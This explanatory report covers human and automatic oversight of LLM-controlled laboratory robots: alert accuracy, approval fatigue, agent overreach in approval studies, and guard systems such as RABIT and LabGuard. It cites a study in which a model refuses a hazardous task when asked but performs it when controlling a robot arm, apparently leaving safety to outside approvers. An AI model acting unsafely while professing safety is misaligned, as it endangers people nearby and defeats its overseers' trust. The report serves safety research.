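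The drop in physical demand was almost inevitable, since the chemists were reading answers from a script instead of polishing an electrode. The group also used one-tailed tests, which look only for improvement, on 16 questions. If ORGANA had made no difference, we would still expect about one question to reach significance by chance. More than that did, so some of the benefit is probably real.

The robot's measurements agreed well with the chemists'. The tests by chemists gave a combined slope of −62.7 millivolts per pH unit, compared with −61.3 for ORGANA, and the first bend of the line was at almost the same pH. This is reassuring about the robot, but it can't show whether the participants' answers improved anything, because ORGANA's data came from separate runs. During the user study, the robot did no chemistry and the software replayed stored values from an earlier experiment.

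All eight chemists saw potential for automating repetitive laboratory work, and nearly all found ORGANA easy to talk to, though they were split on whether to speak or type. They wanted to know what was happening during a run, and all valued the summary at the end. Half were unsure whether they would trust a robot to run the experiments from start to finish.

### When is an alarm real?

For each participant, the group planted one error in a series of six experiments by repeating the value from the previous experiment. ORGANA caught seven of the eight errors. It also raised three false alarms in the other 40 experiments.

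These samples are small. Seven out of eight is 87.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 47 to 99.7 percent. Three false alarms out of 40 is 7.5 percent, with an interval from 1.6 to 20 percent. The intervals may be too narrow, because they treat every experiment as a separate trial. If all eight sessions replayed the same stored run, the 40 sound experiments were about five sets of readings, each shown eight times. Since every planted error was of the same kind, the one miss suggests that the LLM doesn't always judge similar data the same way.

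A chemist who gets an alert wants to know something else, which is how likely it is that something has really gone wrong. This depends on how common errors are:

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,e}{s\,e + f\,(1-e)}$$

Here *e* is the share of experiments that go wrong, *s* is the share of errors that set off an alarm, and *f* is the share of sound experiments that set off an alarm. The table uses ORGANA's rates of 87.5 percent for *s* and 7.5 percent for *f*.

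| Experiments that go wrong | Alarms per 1,000 experiments | Real alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6, as in the user study | 208 | 146 | 70% |
| 1 in 10 | 155 | 88 | 56% |
| 1 in 20 | 115 | 44 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 9 | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 76 | 1 | 1% |

If one experiment in 100 goes wrong, about one alarm in ten is real. That share would be about 39 percent if the detection and false-alarm rates were both at the favourable ends of their intervals, and about 2 percent if both were at the unfavourable ends.

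As the robot improves, the laboratory gets better data but more false alarms for each real fault. If each action succeeds 99 percent of the time and every failure spoils the reading, about one measurement in six goes wrong, and most alarms are real. At 99.9 percent per action, fewer than one alarm in five would be real.

The alarms are still useful. If one experiment in 100 has an error, an experiment that raises no alarm has only about a 0.14 percent chance of being wrong. If each alert takes 1.3 minutes, as in the study, 83 alerts take less than two hours. That is about 12 minutes for each real error found, less than the robot takes for one measurement. This estimate is optimistic because the participants were already present and had no real fault to look for. In a series of six solutions with no errors, ORGANA would still call the chemist at least once about 37 percent of the time, and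 the chemist might have to come back from another building.

A laboratory could get rid of most false alarms by having the robot repeat a suspicious measurement before it calls anyone. If false alarms occur independently, only about 0.6 percent of sound experiments would set off two in a row. If one experiment in 100 has a persistent fault, the chance that a call reflects a real error would rise from 11 to about 58 percent, but the system would catch about 77 percent of the errors instead of 87.5. The repeats would add roughly 8 percent to the robot's working time. A passing fault, such as an air bubble, might not need a person. But false alarms may not be independent, because an LLM that misreads the expected trend once may well misread it again.

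### What the user study leaves open

The participants had good reasons to judge ORGANA favorably. Darvish and colleagues thank members of the Matter Lab, the research group of Alán Aspuru-Guzik, one of the paper's senior authors, for taking part. None of the chemists belonged to the team that built ORGANA, but some probably knew the people who did. A member of that team was also in the room throughout.

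The participants were told in the instructions that one result would be deliberately inconsistent and that they would have to "look into" it. They couldn't overlook the alert, and there was no loose tube or stuck pump to find. The troubleshooting time therefore measures how quickly someone can reply to a message, not how well they can find a fault.

More importantly, no condition ran ORGANA without human input. The manual condition differs from ORGANA in almost everything, and the CLAIRify condition involves more human input than ORGANA does. Neither can show what would have happened to the data if ORGANA had carried on after each strange reading.

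A better test would plant realistic faults, run ORGANA with its alerts on and off, and count how many final diagrams were right. If half were right without alerts and 90 percent with them, about 20 runs in each group would probably be enough to show the difference. Those 40 runs would take nearly 70 hours of robot time, which is a lot for a research group but not impossible.

AutoLabs offers a partial comparison, because its developers ran it both alone and with people. According to R&D World, an expert systems engineer working with AutoLabs got significantly better protocols than the system produced alone, but non-experts who answered its clarifying questions got less accurate protocols than it produced without their answers.

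Asking a person a question doesn't help if they don't know the answer. The LLM's guess about a stirring speed may be better than a beginner's, but the system probably treats the beginner's answer as an instruction. This is a problem for methods such as KnowNo, whose promised success rate depends on the person answering correctly. The AutoLabs evidence comes from one laboratory and one instrument, and it concerns protocols rather than finished experiments, but it is a reason not to count every human contact as a safeguard.

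An expert can supply knowledge the LLM lacks and still proofread its output poorly. Besides the caps on the wrong plate, the expert missed that the final protocols lacked some stirring commands and that one contained an unintended delay, which disabled a timed experiment.

No newer study appears to have tested whether chemists' oversight improves the results of an LLM-planned laboratory. Liu and colleagues let their agent choose its own measurements within limits that a researcher had approved, but they still list a tested trigger for human intervention among their next steps.

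### Watching machines that usually work

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before LLMs. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people to do the rest and to watch the machine. She cited experiments in which even motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. A quinone series lasts over an hour and a half, so a chemist who tried to watch all of it would probably lose concentration during the second solution.

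ORGANA's alerts spare the chemist from watching the robot, but they don't solve the other problem Bainbridge described, the loss of skill. Someone who hasn't polished an electrode for a year may not recognise the signs of a badly polished one. The user study couldn't detect such a loss, because every participant had done the experiment by hand shortly before.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in 2010. They described complacency, in which people check a reliable machine too little, and automation bias, in which people let its advice replace their own judgment. Someone with automation bias may overlook a fault because no alarm has sounded, or follow a wrong instruction. They found both problems among experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate either. A chemist overseeing ORGANA might accept a finished report because no alert came, or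 adjust a working pump because of a false alert.

### Approving what an agent wants to do

The newest evidence on whether people catch errors comes from research on AI agents that handle email, files and software. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The tasks required 11, and the other seven went beyond what anyone had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

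One group had to approve every action. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the whole day's actions, or about eight seconds each, and approved 40.3 percent of the actions that went too far. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants still approved 46.1 percent of the actions that went too far.

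The second result matters for laboratories because the person missed almost half the problems even though the model chose its questions very well. The model asked about every problem, and seven out of ten of its questions concerned a real one, the same proportion as ORGANA's alarms in the user study. Chemists might do better with ORGANA, because it warns them explicitly that something looks wrong, whereas the model's prompts in this experiment described each action neutrally.

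Some of these approvals were probably a matter of taste. In the group that approved everything, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Without that action, the group's approval rate for overreach falls to 32 percent. Taste matters less in a laboratory, where a waste beaker is either the right one or the wrong one. Yan's participants also had nothing real at stake, and their sessions of about 11 minutes were too short to test how attention changes over a working day.

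The participants felt in control regardless of what the system let through. Yan found no reliable differences between the groups' ratings of control, even though a third group, which set rules in advance, blocked considerably less. The favourable answers to ORGANA's questionnaires are therefore poor evidence that its users could have stopped a bad experiment.

Human oversight seems to get worse in longer sessions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" gradually stop paying attention. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful person would approve them too.

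A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. The software site Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent, while an automatic classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. People blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. The quantum-dot experiment had 236 pipetting commands, so someone approving them one by one would reach the fiftieth with more than three-quarters still to go.

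Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it was making automatic review the default. The 89 percent also doesn't measure how many safe commands the classifier blocks. The low human score is still hard to dismiss, and it is much lower than the score of Yan's participants, who stopped about 60 percent of the overreach. Those participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, more than a third of which were bad, whereas a programmer reviews technical commands that are nearly always harmless. The programmer's task is closer to that of a chemist reviewing a robot's protocol.

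People also approve harmful actions for reasons other than inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. These are reports of damage, so they can't show how often review works. But laboratory prompts can be uninformative too. A chemist asked to approve "Run the dilution script" wouldn't see from the prompt that line 90 of the script contains the wrong volume.

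### What might keep approval meaningful

The most common suggestion is to tell people more about what they are approving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making an action's consequences clearer and showing whether the action can be reversed. It also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants, because people may approve out of fatigue. A useful approval prompt for a laboratory robot would show that the next step uses the last 2 mL of a sample, not just that the pump will move.

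Asking a chemist to approve each action is sensible, but probably not enough. Yan described every action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and people still approved two in five bad actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information someone needs may lie outside the action they are judging, so a request to approve adding acid would also have to show the running total.

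Some evidence supports asking people for approval less often and about larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts. Plans may contain more to disagree about, and a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous. But the gap suggests that people read plans, which supports having a chemist approve one clear page before the run instead of hundreds of commands during it.

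Letting people set rules in advance worked surprisingly badly. Yan's third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day, and they approved 66.8 percent of the overreach they saw. They blocked 20 percentage points less of it than people who were asked to approve every action. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 but didn't reliably save time once Yan included setup time.

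The few "never" rules worked as intended and automatically blocked 31 actions. A laboratory's equivalent is a limit in a device driver that no one can click past, which engineers can set calmly before an experiment starts. The drawback is that these limits need upkeep. Anthropic describes a similar trade-off with software sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools to prevent certain kinds of damage. Sandboxes are safe, but someone has to reconfigure them for each new capability.

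Where a fixed limit is too crude, a second model could review each action, as Claude Code's classifier does. Its effect would depend heavily on whether flagged actions were blocked or sent to a person for approval. Suppose the classifier flags 89 percent of dangerous actions and people approve 46 percent of those, as Yan's second group did. Only about 48 percent of the dangerous actions would be stopped, whereas blocking every flagged action would stop 89 percent. These rates come from different tests, so the comparison is only illustrative. No one has shown that a classifier can recognise dangerous chemistry as well as dangerous software commands, and outright blocking would also stop some good experiments.

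Companies that make agents have begun to set stricter controls on riskier actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites, and refuses some high-risk tasks. A laboratory could similarly let the robot rinse a probe without asking, require approval to use up a scarce sample, and forbid it to heat a sealed vessel. This should reduce the number of approval requests, but the paper describes Operator's design and does not test whether people review the remaining requests properly.

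A laboratory can plant errors to test whether its chemists are still paying attention. Airport security systems similarly add images of fictitious weapons to luggage X-rays, which keeps screeners from going a whole shift without seeing a threat and lets their employer measure how many they catch. In a robot laboratory, the planted error could be a wrong concentration in a plan awaiting approval, and the software would withdraw the plan if the chemist approved it. The error could also be a false reading in a replayed run, and Darvish and colleagues already have the software for that.

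## Does human oversight prevent physical accidents?

Human oversight can prevent some laboratory accidents, but others happen too quickly for anyone to stop. A robot arm can hit a balance before even an attentive chemist reaches the stop button, whereas a pump that is overfilling a beaker may leave plenty of time to intervene.

A successful run can still be unsafe. If the robot delivers six good quinone readings but its arm swings past a student's face, the run would count as a success in a record of completed experiments, and the near miss probably wouldn't appear there.

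### How much time does a person have?

The distance an arm travels before it stops depends on its speed *v*, the reaction time *t* and the braking deceleration *a*:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. If a person watching needs one second to notice the problem and press the button, the arm travels 55 cm before stopping. A sensor that triggers the brake in 0.05 seconds would stop it within 7.5 cm. If the arm moved at 0.1 metres per second, the person would stop it within about 10 cm, which is still too far on a crowded bench.

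Fast hazards therefore need an automatic safeguard. The strictest kind is an interlock, which prevents an action until a condition is met. For example, an interlock on a guard door can cut the arm's power whenever the door is open. The table gives rough estimates for ordinary benchtop equipment.

| Hazard | Time to react | What a person can do | What has to be automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm hits equipment | Under a second | Spot the bad path in a simulation beforehand | Path checks, speed limits, force-triggered stops |
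| Spill | None if a vessel tips, seconds or minutes if a pump overfills it | Stop the pump and contain the liquid | Limits on tilt and volume |
| Overheating | Minutes if only the heater is at fault, perhaps seconds if a reaction makes its own heat | Switch off a slow heater | A separate temperature cut-off |
| Incompatible materials | Often none once they touch | Reject the plan | A check of what each container already holds |
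| Broken glass | None | Keep others away and clear it up | Path and grip checks |
| Person enters the workspace | Under a second | Keep out, or warn someone else | A door interlock or a presence sensor |

Human oversight is more likely to prevent an accident if the person is in the room. For example, a 100-watt heater warms 100 mL of water by at most about 14 °C per minute, so going from 60 to 80 °C takes nearly a minute and a half. Someone in the room could switch the heater off in time, but someone in another building probably couldn't. ORGANA's alerts would not help either, because they come only at the end of a measurement.

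A person's last good opportunity to prevent an accident with incompatible materials is usually when approving the plan, before the run. Reviewers miss many errors, so the laboratory also needs a check when the robot pours.

### Upright vessels and slow arms

ORGANA requires the arm to keep vessels upright, which prevents one kind of spill. This works without a sensor or a person because the arm never receives a path that would tip the liquid out.

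An upright vessel can still spill if the arm moves it abruptly. When a beaker accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the liquid's surface tilts by about 6 degrees. In a beaker 4 cm across, the liquid rises only about 2 mm at one side, so the tilt matters mainly when the beaker is nearly full. A constraint that keeps the beaker upright also doesn't help if the gripper drops it.

In the self-building laboratory, Bai and colleagues limit the arm's speed, which gives people more time to react and makes collisions gentler. Halving the speed cuts the arm's kinetic energy to a quarter. Force sensors also detect unexpected contact and trigger a protective stop. But they respond only after the arm has touched something, which may be soon enough to protect a metal casing but too late for thin glass. An operator can also stop the whole workflow at any time through a separate control interface.

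Before the run, AI agents also propose dangerous situations, test them in the digital twin, and turn the risks they find into candidate safety guidelines. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the collision checks cover only the objects in the model, so the checks may miss a bottle someone left on the bench. They add that chemical hazards and uncertain contact need further checks during the run. They don't expect a person to make these checks continuously, because the agents read documents and run code too quickly for anyone to inspect every step.

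### RABIT

Limits built into single devices don't prevent conflicts between them. A robot arm can make a perfectly legal movement into a closed door.

*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that checks for such conflicts. The group developed it at the University of British Columbia with the university's Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory. They collected rules from three months of recorded robot commands, from the laboratory's scripts and from its researchers. Eleven rules apply to most automated laboratories. For instance, the arm can't enter a device whose door is closed, and the door can't close while the arm is inside. Four more are specific to the Hein Lab, including one that allows only containers with stoppers into the centrifuge.

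RABIT uses preconditions and effects to check commands, much as ORGANA's planner uses them to write a plan. It intercepts each command before the device receives it. If a precondition doesn't hold, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user. For arm movements, it can also run the path in a simulator. After each command, it compares the devices' reported state with the expected one and stops the experiment if they differ, since a mismatch may mean a malfunction.

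Testing a safety checker requires attempting unsafe actions, so the group first used a simulator and then a cheap copy of the laboratory. *Robotic Arm Testbed*, a page by Systopia, the university's computer systems group, describes the testbed as a way to run potentially unsafe programs without risking extensive damage. It has two low-precision robot arms, with cardboard models or toys in place of expensive instruments.

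RABIT caught every violation that the group designed to trigger one of its rules. In a harder test, a collaborator acted as an inexperienced programmer and made 16 unsafe changes to the scripts. RABIT caught eight at first, 12 after the group improved it, and 13 when the simulator was added. The table shows the results for the improved version without the simulator.

| Worst likely damage | Planted bugs | Caught |
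|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Damage to walls, the arm's platform or cheap equipment | 6 | 4 |
| Broken expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |

RABIT's final detection rate of 81 percent probably overstates how well it would detect new bugs, because the group improved it after seeing which bugs it had missed. The first result, eight out of 16, is a fairer guide, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 25 to 75 percent. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating the detection rate as the likelihood of catching unsafe behaviour in practice.

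RABIT initially didn't detect collisions between the two arms, because converting their positions to a shared coordinate system gave an average error of 3 cm. The group solved this by letting only one arm move at a time or by putting a virtual wall between them. In another case, RABIT had the dimensions of the arm but not of the vial in its gripper, so the vial hit the platform and broke. When a script left out the command to pick up a vial, the experiment continued without one. RABIT couldn't detect this because the gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera monitored the experiment.

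RABIT raised no false alarms during these tests and added about 0.03 seconds per command, or about two seconds with the simulator. To set it up, one Hein Lab researcher trained for half an hour and spent about three hours describing the equipment, and the group then spent about four more hours debugging the description. One mistake was a minus sign in a position that should have been positive. The researcher said they couldn't have done it without help, but RABIT then caught every unsafe scenario they tried.

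People wrote the scripts without an LLM, so all the bugs were human programming errors. The rules should apply equally to an LLM's commands, though an LLM may make mistakes that the rules don't cover.

RABIT's largest omission is that it doesn't account for people standing near the robot. Staff at the Berlinguette Lab, another laboratory the group visited, had used safety sensors but abandoned them because of malfunctions and the risk of frequent false alarms. Stopping the arm can also create a hazard. Wattoo and colleagues point out that someone may bump into it if it halts while holding a volatile substance.

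### Turning written rules into guards

Someone had to write RABIT's rules in a form a computer could check, but most safety rules are sentences in a manual. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate these sentences into rules that software can check. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach becomes a record of the two substances, the actions it applies to (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check and the response. Before the robot pours, the software looks up what the receiving container holds and can block the action.

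The group tested the translated rules on 100 scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. The guards caught 41 of the 70 and raised seven false alarms. With perfect translations written by people, they caught 54, so better translation could prevent 13 more accidents. Catching the other 16 would require checks that the software lacked, such as one that tracks the heat a reaction gives off.

*LabGuard*'s main result is that unsafe events fell from 39.5 to 23.8 percent. Its results table shows that the 39.5 percent comes from guards translated by the model before its special training, not from a robot without guards. The drop therefore measures the effect of better translation rather than the full effect of having guards.

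A separate pouring test does include an unguarded robot. The full system reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt and raised the success rate from 10 to 40 percent. Most of the reduction in violations came from limits on the arm's position, joints and speed, which on their own lowered the figure to 0.9. The guarded robot was much safer but still unreliable, failing in 60 percent of attempts. All of this took place in simulation, and Yang and colleagues state that it doesn't establish safety in a real laboratory.

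### Does the LLM recognise the danger?

An LLM that recognised hazards well could refuse a dangerous instruction before any guard had to act. Researchers often test hazard recognition with written questions. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, reports that current models showed significant safety failures on LabSafety Bench, a set of questions about laboratory hazards.

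A model that scores well on written questions might still control a robot unsafely. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra as the controller of a small robot arm in a household setting. The model received camera images and an instruction to work towards the user's goal. It could decline a hazardous instruction when asked about safety and still carry it out when controlling the arm.

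The proposed remedy is to ask the same model a separate safety question before the arm moves. The researchers tested this by giving the model the two camera images from the start of each of 15 robot trials. The check didn't run during the trials, so the test shows what its result would have been. The sample is small, and laboratory hazards may be harder to judge from the starting images, because a beaker that is harmless at the start of a run may contain acid by the fortieth action.

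The wording of the robot's instructions may have contributed to the problem. According to the instructions, a scorer would judge the model's success and "safety approvers" would restrict movements that were too fast or out of bounds. A model could reasonably infer that it was not responsible for safety. But the approvers restrict only how the arm moves, not what task it performs. Bai and colleagues conclude that a laboratory's guardrails must not depend on the model refusing unsafe instructions.

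*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' safety in conversation with their safety in robot control, includes laboratory scenes. In one, a beaker of used culture medium stands near a sink, a full biohazard bin and a container labelled only for watery waste between pH 5 and 9. The robot's first task is to rinse a measuring cylinder. Even during this ordinary job, the labels restrict where the robot may put the liquids around it. A check for collisions alone would miss a liquid put in the wrong place, and a person watching the arm might miss it too, because nothing would break.

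### Frameworks that still need testing

*Safe-SDL* calls the underlying problem the "syntax-to-safety gap", meaning that a correctly written command can still be physically dangerous. CLAIRify's m-CPBA procedure, for example, was valid but badly cooled.

The framework first defines the conditions under which the laboratory may operate, such as permitted temperatures and chemical combinations. It then uses a control barrier function to keep the equipment within them. If *h* is the remaining safety margin, the controller requires that

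$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

where *γ* sets how quickly the margin may shrink. Suppose the limit is 80 °C, so that *h* is 80 minus the current temperature, and *γ* is 0.1 per minute. At 60 °C, the temperature may rise by up to 2 °C per minute, and at 75 °C by only 0.5 °C per minute. If the LLM asks for full power, the controller chooses the closest setting that meets this condition. It can do so many times a second, with no need for a person to watch the thermometer.

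The method assumes that the controller has enough influence over the temperature. If a reaction makes heat faster than the vessel can lose it, the temperature will keep rising even with the heater off. *LabGuard* has no check for this hazard either, so the laboratory would need a way to cool the vessel or to rule out such reactions at the planning stage.

*Safe-SDL* also treats each operation as a transaction, like a bank transfer. The software receives the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, checks it against the limits, carries it out and confirms the result. If any stage fails, the system stops and tries to return to the earlier state. Returning to the earlier state makes sense before the physical step. After that step, the software can still release a reserved pump, but it can't separate liquids the pump has mixed.

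*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework whose safety component is also called Safe-SDL. The component checks each command before the device receives it, then monitors the experiment, including during long waits. Its rules can refer to time, for example by requiring a solution to stay below 60 °C throughout a 30-minute wait. The software can then track whether the rule holds and by what margin, which is 3 °C if the highest temperature so far is 57 °C.

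When that margin becomes too small, the system is meant to block further actions and start a planned shutdown. If a measurement is out of date or the model's confidence is low, the system can ask a person for confirmation or restrict itself to reading instruments. This division of work seems sensible because the person answers questions when there is time to do so, and the software handles the rest. Zhang and colleagues say that systematic tests on hardware, including safety tests, have not yet been done.

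*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares these laboratories with other autonomous technologies, such as self-driving cars, and argues that safety needs more attention as robots take on a wider range of chemistry. It describes possible accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures. As a perspective article, it offers reasons to build safeguards rather than evidence that a particular one works.

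| Proposal | How far testing has gone |
|---|---|
| ORGANA's upright constraint | Used on a real arm in two kinds of experiment |
| Self-Building Labs' speed limits, force stops and operator stop | Used on real equipment |
| RABIT | Planted bugs on a physical testbed, plus a small trial in a working laboratory |
| LabGuard | Simulation only |
| *Safe-SDL* | A design, supported by an analysis of existing systems |
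| Zhang and colleagues' framework | A design with some initial control software |

### What accident records would have to show

None of these studies compares accident rates in supervised and unsupervised laboratories. In 2024, Wattoo and colleagues had no quantitative safety data to compare RABIT against and could report only anecdotes, such as glass doors that broke because a programmer had forgotten the command to open them. These anecdotes don't show how often accidents happen or whether someone standing nearby would have prevented them.

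To calculate an accident rate, laboratories would have to log every run, not just the ones that went wrong. For each run, they should record how long the robot worked, what hazards were present, and whether a person was watching, on call or absent. For each accident or near miss, they should also record what happened, how serious it was or could have been, and whether a person or an automatic safeguard stopped it. California has set a precedent by requiring companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions.

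Serious accidents are probably too rare for one laboratory to study alone. Suppose they happen in one unsupervised run in 1,000, and supervision halves the rate. A study would need about 47,000 runs in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 percent significance level. If every run lasted as long as a quinone series, that would take more than nine years of continuous robot time per group.

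Counting near misses would give an answer sooner. If they happened in one run in 50 and supervision halved that rate, about 2,400 runs in each group would be enough. Several laboratories could collect that many together, and some of the counts could come from safeguard logs, since every blocked command or force-triggered stop can be logged. The result would be useful only if near misses had much the same causes as serious accidents. How often the arm bumps vials, for example, may be a poor guide to the risk of fire.

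A simple comparison between laboratories could also mislead. Chemists are likely to supervise their most dangerous experiments and leave routine ones unattended, so supervised runs might have more accidents even if supervision helped. A fairer study would randomly assign similar experiments to run with or without supervision, using only procedures safe enough to leave unattended.

The study would have to count injuries separately from damage to equipment, because a chemist who stays at the bench to protect the apparatus could be hit by the robot or splashed by a spill. Supervising from behind a screen or through a camera might keep much of the benefit without that exposure, at least for hazards that develop slowly enough for the chemist to react.

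## How much do autonomous laboratories still depend on people?

In several laboratories that developers and journalists describe as running almost without people, people still choose the goals, fill the bottles, free jammed parts and decide what the results mean. The robots in some of these laboratories do work alone for hours, but a study comparing supervised and unsupervised robots would have trouble finding laboratories that are truly unsupervised. It is much harder to find out how often people do these tasks than which tasks they do.

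### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has one of the strongest claims to autonomy. A user types a request, and six LLM agents search the literature, design a procedure, check reagent stocks, write the control code and run it. People only restock reagents and service the hardware (Freedom Bunker, *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores*, 2026). The group published its results in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, according to *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (Nakamura, 2026).

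The group had described its most demanding test more than a year earlier, in a preprint by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*. The task was to store a short sentence in DNA and read it back. The agents translated the sentence into 78 DNA strands of eight letters each. In each strand, four letters encoded its place in the message, three held data and one was for error correction. Machines then built the strands letter by letter, stored and sequenced them, and software turned the sequences back into text. The decoded sentence matched the original. The run used 25 instruments and took 162.9 hours, or nearly a week.

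The run had 9,365 hardware steps, roughly one a minute. A step is a single call to a device function, such as setting a temperature, so it is smaller than one of ORGANA's 19 actions. For the *Nature* version, Nakamura reports 11,382 operations, which would take about 198 hours at the preprint's pace. That figure may come from a second, longer run, or the group may have counted differently. The preprint describes only one complete cycle, and one success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 percent.

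The result is easy to check without relying on the LLM's assessment of its own work, because the decoded text either matches the original or doesn't. The task also tolerates errors. In a test strand, each letter attached correctly 97.7 percent of the time on average, so only about 83 percent of the eight-letter strands were complete. A sequencer reads many copies of each strand, so the message can still be recovered when some copies are flawed, but an experiment with a single irreplaceable sample would lack this protection.

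The agents also corrected several of their own mistakes. While preparing a genetic test, the coding agent detected that its program left out a reagent transfer, so the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells. It also added a command, without being asked, to close the tubes and prevent evaporation. When another experiment was using the heater, the agents rewrote a procedure to use a different instrument that could hold the same temperature.

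These are all errors in planning or scheduling. The preprint describes no dropped tubes or leaks and gives no count of faults or retries during the week. Perhaps nothing broke, or the software recovered on its own. The group suspects that a physical problem, clumping magnetic beads, caused most of the missing letters in the DNA, and it hoped to fix this later.

The preprint's abstract describes work "without human intervention", but the section on the week-long run makes an exception for refilling reagents. It doesn't report the number of refills or how long they took. People also did some of the work before and after the machines ran. In the experiments that led up to the storage test, users set the threshold for a positive genetic test and told the agents to prioritize yield over speed. The researchers saved the resulting DNA-building procedure so that the agents could reuse it. They also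 checked the strands on a gel, which separates DNA by length, probably by hand, since the preprint's diagram of the platform shows no gel equipment.

DNA work may also be unusually easy to automate. In Mosregtoday's *ИИ-лаборатория без людей*, the roboticist Alexander Panov points out that its procedures are well standardised and its results can be verified. He thinks people are still needed for unusual syntheses, for weighing substances and for loading samples into furnaces or centrifuges.

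### GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design experiments in cell-free protein synthesis, which makes a protein in a mixture of cell components instead of in living cells. The mixture has many ingredients in varying amounts, so there are far too many possible recipes to try them all. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a 40 percent lower cost and a 27 percent higher titer (the amount of protein per unit of volume).

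Reports differ on how long the project took. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives two months and more than 36,000 mixtures, while *Will self-driving robot labs replace biologists?*, a summary of a *Nature* news story, gives six months and more than 30,000. GPT-5's release in August 2025 and the preprint's appearance on 5 February 2026 were about six months apart, so the longer figure may cover the whole project and the shorter one only the experiments. At 36,000 mixtures, the robots would have tested about 600 a day over two months, or 200 a day over six.

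The same summary lists "human overseers" as part of the system, alongside the LLM and the robots. At least one human decision probably affected the result. The team gave GPT-5 access to new reagents, and according to Scientific American, the model tried to include as many as it could. GPT-5 could choose only from reagents that people had supplied, so if the new ones made the recipe cheaper, some of the credit belongs to whoever selected them. Repeating the search with only the original reagents would show how much the new ones contributed.

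### The Chalmers yeast laboratory

The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes a system that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built to propose hypotheses about yeast and test them with robots. The researchers collected about 60,000 known relationships in yeast biology, and a program searched them for logical rules. The rules, combined with measurements of the chemicals inside the cells, led to 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. An LLM then designed the experiments and translated them into instructions for the machines.

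People chose the hypotheses to test, which covered five of the 16 amino acids. They also set the scientific scope and the safety limits, carried sample plates between workstations and restocked supplies. A conveyor could carry the plates without changing the science, but a different choice of hypotheses could have led to different discoveries.

The laboratory's best result came from a failed prediction. The system had proposed that glutamate, an amino acid, would protect yeast from formic acid, but the experiment didn't support this. The researchers fed the new measurements back into the software, which then proposed a related compound, aminoadipate. In the robots' tests, it improved growth in formic acid by about 7 percent for each additional millimole per litre. If The Brighter Side has the sequence right, a person restarted the loop at the step that led to this discovery. That may have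 taken a click or an afternoon of cleaning data, and the discovery was much more autonomous if it took only a click.

### On call at A-Lab

A-Lab makes inorganic materials from powders at the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes a night there. The machines mix the powders, bake them and examine them with X-rays, and each result feeds into the next experiment. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

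Some faults are easier to repair this way than others. The student might free a jammed rack by backing the arm away and trying again, but a spill or an empty container may have to wait until someone comes in. If the robots stop at 2 a.m. and the first person arrives at 8 a.m., the laboratory loses six hours. A sample in a hot furnace can also go on reacting after the robots stop.

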